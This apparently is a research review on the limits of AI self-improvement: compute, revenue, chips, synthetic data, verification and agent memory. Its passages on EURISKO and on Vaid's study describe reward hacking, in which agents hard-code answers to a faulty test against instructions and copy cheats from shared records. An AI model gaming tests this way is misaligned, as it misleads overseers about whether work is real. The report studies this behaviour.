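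The data also have a serious gap, because laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every laboratory in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats Epoch AI's estimate that final training took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year, which would mean that everything else cost about nine times as much as final training. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio was constant, because σ depends only on changes. If the true ratio changed, both estimates of σ could be wrong, especially the one based on full-size experiments, because a constant ratio implies that the number of such experiments a laboratory could afford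 never changed.

How much scarce compute limits research depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models. A laboratory can run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of full size with the compute needed for one at full size. If the small ones are just as informative, scarce compute is much less of a problem. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI will be no better than people at drawing conclusions from small runs. If it turns out to be better, compute would limit research less as models improved.

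Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human thinking in research, but leaves out experimental compute and acknowledges that it therefore can't show when a compute shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Do good ideas work at small scale?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some evidence that much AI research can be done with few chips. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on only eight Nvidia H100 chips. However, among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

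Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead tried to measure each innovation's contribution. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, those they tested reduced it about eightfold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted almost 22-fold. The total was still below 100-fold when they included published estimates for improvements they couldn't test.

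Gundlach's group then trained models of increasing size in two designs, the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. If that trend continues up to the amounts of compute laboratories used in 2023, the advantage grows to about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more text, known as Chinchilla scaling, cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the group could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

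The 350-fold figure is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from models with fewer than 30 million weights, so a small error in the LSTM's trend would change it a lot. But the direction of the result is unfavorable for a loop with fixed compute. A laboratory that can't add compute would gain less from algorithms that help more at larger scale, and it might never discover them, because they could look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test.

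The result also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. Suppose a laboratory trains the same improved transformer every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Part of the threefold annual gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration may therefore come from growth in compute rather than better ideas. If so, the return to research is lower than they assumed and the loop is further from the threshold.

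Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scale, and they illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute) × training compute

If training compute is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips.

They also reply that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their compute was growing. If compute had been scarce, researchers would have had no reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would instead look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This is plausible, but gains at small scale stayed below 100-fold over eleven years, even though academic groups had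 strong reason to look for them. Nobody yet knows what a leading laboratory with thousands of agents would find if it worked only on small runs.

### Where the chips go now

Like OpenAI, two much smaller Chinese companies spent most of their research compute budgets on things other than final training. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, based on figures the companies disclosed when they listed on the stock market. The rest went to experiments, but also to producing artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often, so their share of the computing operations is probably smaller than their share of the money.

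The world's supply of chips is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading laboratories' spending on compute is growing faster than that supply, with Anthropic's rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

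A growing part of this compute runs agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a hundredfold rise in the share that goes to coding agents, which must therefore have started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI cautions that such figures show adoption and do not by themselves measure research progress. Epoch AI found that by October the value of the coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

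A chip that runs an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI's shift suggests that early in 2026 it expected extra agents to be more useful than the experiments they displaced. That could reverse as agents take up a larger share of compute. Chips' capacity to run agents is also growing faster than their raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. If this continues, the number of agents will grow faster than the number of experiments, and it will matter more whether one can substitute for the other.

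### Revenue that buys compute

The calculations so far hold the supply of chips fixed, but a laboratory with a better model can sell more of its services and spend the money on chips. Compute then becomes part of the loop. This can happen quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025.

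Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories still pay for most of their spending with investors' money. For now, the loop depends heavily on what investors expect a better model to earn. This can make the loop faster, because laboratories get the money before they make the sales, but investors could also lose confidence and stop funding it.

Adding revenue gives an extended condition for acceleration. The gain from AI's own research, the gain from spending revenue on training compute and data, and the gain from spending revenue on experiments and agents must together exceed 1:

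a × c / (1 − d) + y × t + a × y × e / (1 − d) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity:

- a: the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability
- c: the effect of capability on new discoveries
- d: the direct effect of current efficiency on new discoveries
- y: the effect of capability on revenue
- t: the combined effect of training compute and data on capability
- e: the combined effect of experimental and inference compute on new discoveries

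If y is 0, only the loop through AI research remains, and the condition is the earlier one in a different form.

If d is 0.4, a is 2 and c is 0.2, AI's own research contributes 0.67, which is below the threshold of 1. If each 1% gain in capability also adds only 0.1% to revenue, then y is 0.1. With t at 2 and e at 0.5, spending on training adds 0.2 and spending on research adds 0.17, for a total of 1.03. A fairly weak revenue loop can therefore push a laboratory over the threshold if its research loop is already fairly strong. If y × t alone exceeded 1, progress would accelerate even if AI did no research, because selling models and buying chips would be enough.

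Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this version of the condition, which needs five more elasticities than the basic one. The condition also assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to revenue. That is reasonable for one company, which can buy more chips without much affecting their price, but less so when the largest buyers all expand at once. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Researchers also compete with customers for chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year.

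For a while, Anthropic and OpenAI can expand their compute faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the industry could make chips.

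### AI that designs and builds chips

AI could also speed up chipmaking. Forethought considers two such loops, using the same measure *r* as for software. In one, AI takes over design work at companies such as Nvidia and at the manufacturers that supply them. In the other, AI and robots also build the factories and the chips.

For chip design, Forethought starts from an estimate that *r* has recently been about 5, counting all research inputs. It cuts this to 3 because human thinking makes up perhaps 60 percent of those inputs, then doubles it to 6 because better chips allow smarter models as well as more copies of them. It then lowers the estimate to about 4 because further improvements get harder to find, and somewhat more to allow for physical limits. The result is still well above the 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden estimated for software. For chip production, *r* starts at about 1, because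 twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. For loops running together, it adds their *r* values and gets about 75 percent for software and chip design combined and 90 percent for all three. These are rough judgements from what Forethought calls a rough research note. They assume that AI and robots have fully automated the work and that no regulation or other human obstacle slows it.

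The loops that look strongest are also the slowest. A laboratory can use a better training method in its next run, but a better chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed before it can train anything, and a new factory takes even longer. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, with an R of 1.2, lengthening the delay from six months to two years would raise the minimum doubling time of a boost from 1.9 years to 7.6. Chip loops are therefore unlikely to keep a software loop going if it runs short of experiments within a year or two, though they could determine whether progress accelerates over a decade.

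### Power, capital and local opposition

Until then, more compute mostly means more data centres, which need electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling each year, OpenAI would need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates the power consumption of all the world's AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. OpenAI's internal forecast is for slower growth, with capacity reaching the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

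The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, 50 gigawatts would cost $2.5 trillion. The article, which introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, concludes that capital has become the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes instead that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

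These views are compatible if they refer to different periods. Money has been available so far, but five of the largest builders of data centres were on course to be spending more on them by the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Further growth would therefore depend increasingly on borrowing and outside investors. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The world economy could support that for long only if AI made it grow much faster.

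Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That is small compared with the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. But the total excludes projects that companies delayed or never proposed because they expected resistance, and opposition could grow as companies build more and larger sites.

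None of these limits would make compute shrink. Even with constant spending, laboratories would keep adding chips, and each generation of chips does more for the same money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower compute growth would delay progress if experimental compute were the only limit on research. The paper measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

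They then applied OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years. In the model, extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing to progress, so a self-sustaining software loop is impossible by assumption. The delays would be shorter if agents can learn much more from each experiment than people do.

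## Can it produce its own data and judge its own results?

Even with enough chips, a laboratory would need training data and a way to tell whether a change had improved its models. People wrote most of the text that models first learn from, and they still set the goals and tests for much of the work AI agents do. A loop without human researchers would have to train partly on data produced by AI and rely on AI to judge the results.

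### How models lose information

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the danger with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose odds match those ten rolls. If no 2 comes up, the new die can never show a 2, and neither can any later die made the same way, because each die is the only source of information for the next. Each number has about a 16 percent chance of not appearing in ten rolls, so on average about one of the six disappears in the first round.

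Something similar can happen when a language model learns from another model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. The training text is a finite sample, so rare facts may be missing from it. The model may also be too simple to represent the text fully, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model. Each generation of models learns its predecessor's errors and adds its own. The paper proves that in the simplest case, where each generation learns only from the one before, the process ends with a single output repeated forever.

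The experimenters also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it predict each passage from the one before, and trained the next generation on those predictions. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. But the average damage was limited. Even when the experimenters kept none of the original articles, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When they kept a random tenth of the articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

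Later work made collapse look much easier to avoid. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that it no longer occurs if laboratories add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One group called this collapse because the model had got worse, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error stayed bounded. Schaeffer's group argues that the most alarming predictions assume laboratories delete their old data after each generation, which they don't, but it still considers the loss of rare cases a real threat.

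The question isn't fully settled. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which models collapse even when trained on a mix of real and synthetic data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. In any case, old data can only stop a model from forgetting, but a research loop has to learn things that neither the old data nor the current model contains.

### Where new information can come from

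A separate verifier can supply information that the model lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. They had it produce new digits, threw out those the verifier rejected, and retrained it on the rest. After 40 rounds, its digits looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the digits degraded severely.

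The verifier also limits how far the generator can improve. In a simplified mathematical model, Yi's group proved that repeated retraining moves the generator's estimate towards the verifier's. Suppose the generator's estimate of some quantity starts 30 percent too low, and the verifier's is 10 percent too high. The generator improves until it reaches the true value, then gets worse until it too is 10 percent too high. A stricter verifier changes how fast the generator gets there, but not its final estimate.

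Executable tests and fixed rules can verify a model's results better than another model can, because they don't share the first model's misconceptions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi entirely from games against itself. Huxiu's Chinese-language history of self-improving AI, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), points out that people had fixed the rules and the reward for winning, and that AlphaZero could only get better at those games.

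Experiments give AI research its own source of outside information. When an agent trains two small models to test a data filter, the result depends on how neural networks learn, regardless of what the agent expected. A loop could keep learning this way without new human writing if it had enough compute for experiments. Customers are another source. Shumailov's group expects records of genuine human interactions with AI to become more valuable as synthetic text spreads. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which economic growth from AI generates more training data.

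### Better algorithms or better data?

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include any improvement that extra compute can't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of this improvement came from better data, though he admits that he offers little detailed evidence. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to a larger dataset that matches the skills that benchmarks measure. Laboratories also pay doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers. If progress comes from such data, the loop depends on a large human workforce outside the laboratory.

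The main evidence for the opposing view is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate of efficiency gains. It statistically separates gains in how well models use data from gains in how well they use their parameters (weights). It attributes 6.4 percent of the progress between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3 to data efficiency, 0.8 percent to parameter efficiency, and the rest to larger models and datasets. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study for the view that most algorithmic progress reduces the need for data, and that a data shortage would therefore not stop the loop.

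But the same figures also fit Millidge's account. If a newer model needs half as much text, its algorithm may learn more from each page, or the pages may be better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters a great deal for a loop that is short of data, because it could use a better algorithm on text it already has, without having to find or write better pages.

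Millidge proposed to settle the matter by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, comes close to this, using public designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains seem to overlap.

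The models in this experiment were very small, and the benchmarks were relatively easy. Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have room to learn from mediocre text as well. The main value of newer designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. The result also doesn't contradict Gundlach's finding that two innovations account for most of the explained gains, because that study largely left out improvements in data, as Epoch AI notes. Better data probably accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, but its share at the largest scale is unknown.

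Most of the newer datasets in the experiment were selections from the same collection of web pages, so the gains from better selection will eventually run out. Until then, agents may be good at finding them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could train models on different selections and see which works best.

### Can AI build its own training environments?

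Much of the progress of the last two years has come from reinforcement learning, which needs environments, meaning tasks that a model can attempt and a way to score the result. Developers have built working copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb for models to practise on. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including these environments, according to Epoch AI. Millidge takes the need for so much custom-made material as a sign that models still lack a core ability to learn.

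AI can already produce some of its own training data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes "zero-data" training, in which a model invents its own problems and learns by solving them. For example, one copy of the model could write a short program and ask another to predict its output. Running the program gives the right answer, so no person has to mark the prediction. A model can invent a research project just as easily, but it can't run a program to check whether the project is promising.

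Agents have also begun to change their own training materials and environments, although Huxiu finds that people still set the goals and control the evaluation. Letting agents control the evaluation too would be risky, because if an agent wrote an environment with a mistake in its answer key, its successor would learn to repeat the mistake.

### Evaluation as a scarce resource

When agents can produce ideas easily, progress depends more on how many ideas a laboratory can check, and how accurately. Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes, of which 100 are real improvements. A test that passes all 100, but also wrongly passes 5 percent of the rest, lets through 495 useless changes, so only 17 percent of the accepted changes are real improvements. That share stays the same if the agents propose twice as many changes of the same quality, but rises to 29 percent if the test makes half as many false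 passes.

Some kinds of work can be checked easily and reliably. An agent that speeds up a program can time the new version and compare its output with the original's, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that no person would have thought of. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work of this kind, such as making models cheaper to run, than with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

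A choice of research direction is even harder to evaluate. The results may take years, and a laboratory rarely finds out what the projects it turned down would have achieved. Even with a perfect way to check results, a person or an AI system would still need the taste to decide which questions are worth answering.

A model's judgment of its own work is a poor substitute for an outside check. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement has worked best with formal verifiers and worst with a model's own assessment. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that gains from repeated self-revision usually level off within a few rounds, and that models routinely fail to correct errors even when the errors have been located.

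A flawed check does more harm when an optimiser uses it to select candidates. The optimiser keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not it is a real improvement. Early on, real improvements may be the easiest way to raise the score. As they get harder to find, any flaw in the scoring stays just as easy to exploit, so a growing share of the winning candidates exploit it. Repeating the test reduces random noise but doesn't correct the flaw, which gives the same wrong result every time.

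Douglas Lenat ran into this problem with EURISKO, a 1981 program that wrote and rated its own rules. In what researchers now call reward hacking, one rule added its own name to the list of discoverers when other rules made discoveries, and its usefulness rating rose almost to the maximum.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in large teams can check each other's work, but they can also learn reward hacking from each other. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade any way around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated by,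 for example, writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

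Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 percent of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because the "accepted" label works as permission and because the code shows agents a method that passes. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

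The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. The gap was much smaller, 39 versus 32 percent, if the next problem went to a new agent that had nothing but its predecessor's notes.

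Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the code was labelled "accepted". On one problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread must depend heavily on the task.

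Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem was a programming task with a deliberately faulty test. The percentages therefore measure how strongly agents can influence each other, but not how often they do so in real work.

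In a laboratory whose agents accept each other's results, agreement among a thousand agents may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent checks. The timing of warnings also matters. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before the work is accepted.

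### What verification costs

Hidden tests and independent reviews take compute that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) claims that verification accounts for most of the cost of self-improvement. The paper uses "RSI" narrowly, to mean agents that change their own notes, skills or harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and a way of working) while the model's weights stay fixed.

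Zhang and colleagues compared five such methods with an agent that never changed. They ran each on two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, with 105 software-repository tasks and 89 command-line tasks. They counted every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and separated the tokens spent on the tasks from those spent on self-improvement. These are the results for DeepSeek's model on the command-line tasks:

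| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for tasks (millions) | Tokens for self-improvement (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 69.7% | 186 | 0 |
| ReasoningBank | 69.7% | 190 | 9 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 | 716 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 | 418 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 | 578 |
| Simple notes | 78.7% | 214 | 0.3 |

EvoSkill, RRSI and Meta-Harness test possible changes by rerunning the agent on tasks it has already finished. Across all runs, this verification used 78.1, 93.6 and 74.8 percent of their self-improvement tokens, respectively. For RRSI, that was about 61 percent of all its tokens, including those used on the tasks. EvoSkill used 497 million tokens in the runs above to retest versions it already had, partly because Zhang and colleagues had adapted it to a changing set of test tasks.

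The method that used the fewest tokens also did best. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note about what had gone wrong, without ever testing whether the revision helped. Averaged over the four combinations of model and task set, this method used 65.6 to 71.0 percent fewer tokens than the three token-intensive methods, and it solved at least as many tasks as any of them in every combination. But the performance gaps are small (the difference between 78.7 and 77.5 percent is a single task), and each method ran only once in each combination.

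The note-taking agent still relied on verification, because it used the benchmark's own scores to find out which tasks it had failed. In work without such scores, it would have had much less to learn from. A bad note also does limited harm in a series of short tasks, while a bad change to a training run could damage a whole model.

A laboratory could also save money by testing fewer candidates. ELITE, a coding agent, combines promising changes to its own software without first comparing how well they perform on tasks. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that ELITE's self-improvement run was about 8.8 and 3.2 times faster than those of two rivals. ELITE scored 85.6 percent on a coding benchmark, below the rivals' 86.7 and 88.3 percent. Its developers still needed outside tests to establish that score.

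## Do agents keep their work, and does it reach the next model?

Results that pass their checks still have to outlast the agents that produced them. An agent's session may last a few hours, while a project can take weeks and a new model months. Most of what a laboratory learns therefore has to be kept across many sessions, and some of it has to end up in the next model.

### Where the work is stored

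Agents can leave their work in six places:

| Place | What it preserves | What can erase it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The current task and what the agent has seen so far | The end of the session, or a summary that leaves things out | The agent and its harness, at every step |
| Files and logs | Results, failed attempts and reasons for decisions | Deletion, overwriting or the loss of a machine | Anyone with write permission |
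| Code | Methods that others can run | Later changes | Agents in their own copies, but usually only with a reviewer's approval in the shared version |
| Stored memories | Facts, instructions and records of past sessions | Pruning | The agent, its users and clean-up programs |
| Harness changes | Tools and ways of working | A new version, or a return to an old one | The harness's developers and, in some experiments, the agent |
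| Weights | Knowledge and skills from training | Deletion or further training | Whoever can start a training run |

The context is the text a model can see while it works, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its programs. Its length is limited, so in a long session older parts may have to be replaced with a summary. Xia and Wang (2026) warn in *ResearchLoop* that such summaries can drop the claims an agent failed to support, which are often what the next agent most needs to know.

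A full context can distract an agent from its task even when nothing is missing from it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe "goal drift", in which error messages and partial results pile up until the original task is a small part of what the model sees. An agent that set out to find a better data filter might spend hours tidying its test script. They suggest periodically repeating the original instructions in the context.

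Agents use stored memories to carry information from one session to the next. *Experience Graphs* (Liao, He et al., 2026) reports that developers of different agents have independently settled on the same three kinds: facts and preferences, instructions for recurring tasks (known as skills), and searchable records of past sessions. Several products also condense and prune these memories in the background.

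A model can use what is in its weights without looking anything up, but nobody can open the weights and correct one wrong conclusion, as they could in a file. A new model can also read its predecessor's files as soon as it is deployed. A laboratory can therefore pass on some of its agents' work without training the new model on it, if the files are in good order.

### A shared folder for a team of agents

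In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much good records matter. They built AiScientist, a team of agents that takes a description of a research task and tries to produce a working system. A coordinating agent assigns work to specialists that read the research paper, set priorities, write code or run experiments. A specialist starts afresh each time the coordinator calls it, so AiScientist keeps the project in a shared folder.

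The coordinator sees only short summaries and an index of the folder, which keeps its context small. Specialists use the index to find the files they need. Suppose an experiment fails because the learning rate is too high. The experiment specialist writes the failure and its likely cause in a log, then stops. When the coordinator calls a new coding specialist, that agent can read the log and lower the learning rate without repeating the failed run.

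Each file has rules about who writes to it and how. Agents can add to the logs of code changes and experiments but can't rewrite them. The plan and the analysis of the paper each have one current version, and the folder keeps the earlier ones. Agents edit the code directly and record their reasons in the log. Specialists write mainly to their own files but can read the others', so the coding specialist can consult the experiment log but wouldn't normally write in it. Helpers that a specialist calls in for a small job can't write to the folder, so their findings are saved there only if the specialist copies them in.

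The team tested AiScientist on PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce 20 research papers without the original code, and on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions that award medals to good entries. AiScientist had one GPU (a chip used for AI computation) and 24 hours for each task. Running on Z.ai's GLM-5 model, it averaged 33.7 percent on PaperBench. A simpler agent that worked through many more rounds scored 22.4 percent and cost $54.90 per task, compared with $12.20 for AiScientist.

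Without the system of records in its shared folder, AiScientist scored 27.3 percent on PaperBench instead of 33.7 percent, and won medals in 50 percent of competitions instead of 82 percent. It still produced valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but far fewer silver and gold ones. Agents can apparently get a first version working without good records, but need them to keep improving it.

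How the agents spent their time points to the same explanation. With the records, the more successful PaperBench attempts involved more checking and fewer experiments than the less successful ones. Without them, the more successful attempts took many more rounds of coding and experiments, as expected if agents had to rediscover things. In the competitions, AiScientist started slowly and trailed OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, for the first few hours, but it kept improving after Codex's progress largely stopped. In one 23-hour run, AiScientist went through 74 rounds of experiments and beat its own best result 18 times.

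These numbers may overstate the effect of memory alone, because the specialists also use the folder to communicate. Removing it makes them worse at working together as well as at remembering. The tests also can't show whether records from one project help with the next, since each task started in a clean environment and ended within a day.

### A database of everything the agents tried

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tried to make work reusable between projects. Meta's KernelEvolve uses agents to write kernels, small programs that run a model's calculations on a particular kind of chip. Its first version kept records in the running program's memory and in checkpoint files. Crashes destroyed progress, and later searches could not systematically use earlier discoveries. The group then built Trellis, which stores all lasting state in a database.

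The database stores each attempt along with the model's prompt, the program it wrote, the test output and a score. It also links each attempt to the one it grew out of, forming a network that Liao and colleagues call an experience graph. Suppose an agent tries three changes to the same kernel. One crashes, one makes it 10 percent faster and another 30 percent faster. A later agent can look up in the graph which change worked where another failed, instead of searching for it in a written record of the session.

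The search has two loops. The outer loop picks an earlier attempt to build on and gathers the relevant history. The inner loop is a single agent session that makes one new attempt, tests it, saves the result and ends. Everything the agent holds is also in the database, so a crash loses at most one attempt, and any other machine can take over. In production, interrupted sessions have resumed on other machines without losing any saved attempts.

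To test reuse, the group compared searches that had no access to earlier projects with searches that reused them at a low rate (0.1) or a high rate (0.5). Each search made about 100 attempts, and the group averaged three searches for each setting. Without reuse, 55 percent of attempts had bugs, compared with 34 percent at the low rate and 21 percent at the high rate. Searches with reuse made a kernel 1.2 times as fast within about five attempts, while those without it needed 51. Since fixing bugs takes many tokens, reuse also cut the tokens used per working attempt by 52 percent.

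The same records can become training data. A new model can imitate a chain of successful attempts. It can learn which kind of change to prefer from two changes to the same kernel that scored very differently, and a group of attempts from one starting point can supply data for reinforcement learning. The search constantly updates its statistics, such as how often it has explored a branch, so the database logs every update and can reconstruct what an agent knew at each step. Otherwise the training data would pair an agent's decisions with statistics it didn't have when it made them.

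If this works, the data from searches would train a better model, which would then search more effectively. Liao's group has measured recovery and reuse but has not yet shown that a model trained on the records searches any better. Kernels are an unusually favourable case because a laboratory can score each one by running it. The group has since used Trellis to look for faults in Meta's own chips, changing only the scoring and the agents' instructions, but that task also has a clear score. A record of research directions would be much harder to use because few of its entries would have a reliable score.

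### Mistakes persist too

Reuse narrowed KernelEvolve's searches. Agents with a high rate of reuse settled on 8 combinations of strategies, compared with 20 for agents that started from nothing. The best kernel came from a search without reuse and ran 1.49 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.36 times for the best one with reuse. A low rate of reuse kept most of the gain in speed and produced the largest number of very good kernels. Narrower search is a drawback for a research loop, because a search that quickly finds respectable improvements may miss the unusual ones that matter most.

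Wrong conclusions can do more damage than a lack of variety. If an agent tests a good data filter with faulty code and records that it has no effect, later agents may never try it again. If 5 percent of a laboratory's recorded findings are wrong and the errors are independent, a project that relies on 20 findings has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one wrong one. Shared records can also preserve bad habits. Some of Vaid's agents copied cheats from a shared record even after a reviewer had rejected those cheats.

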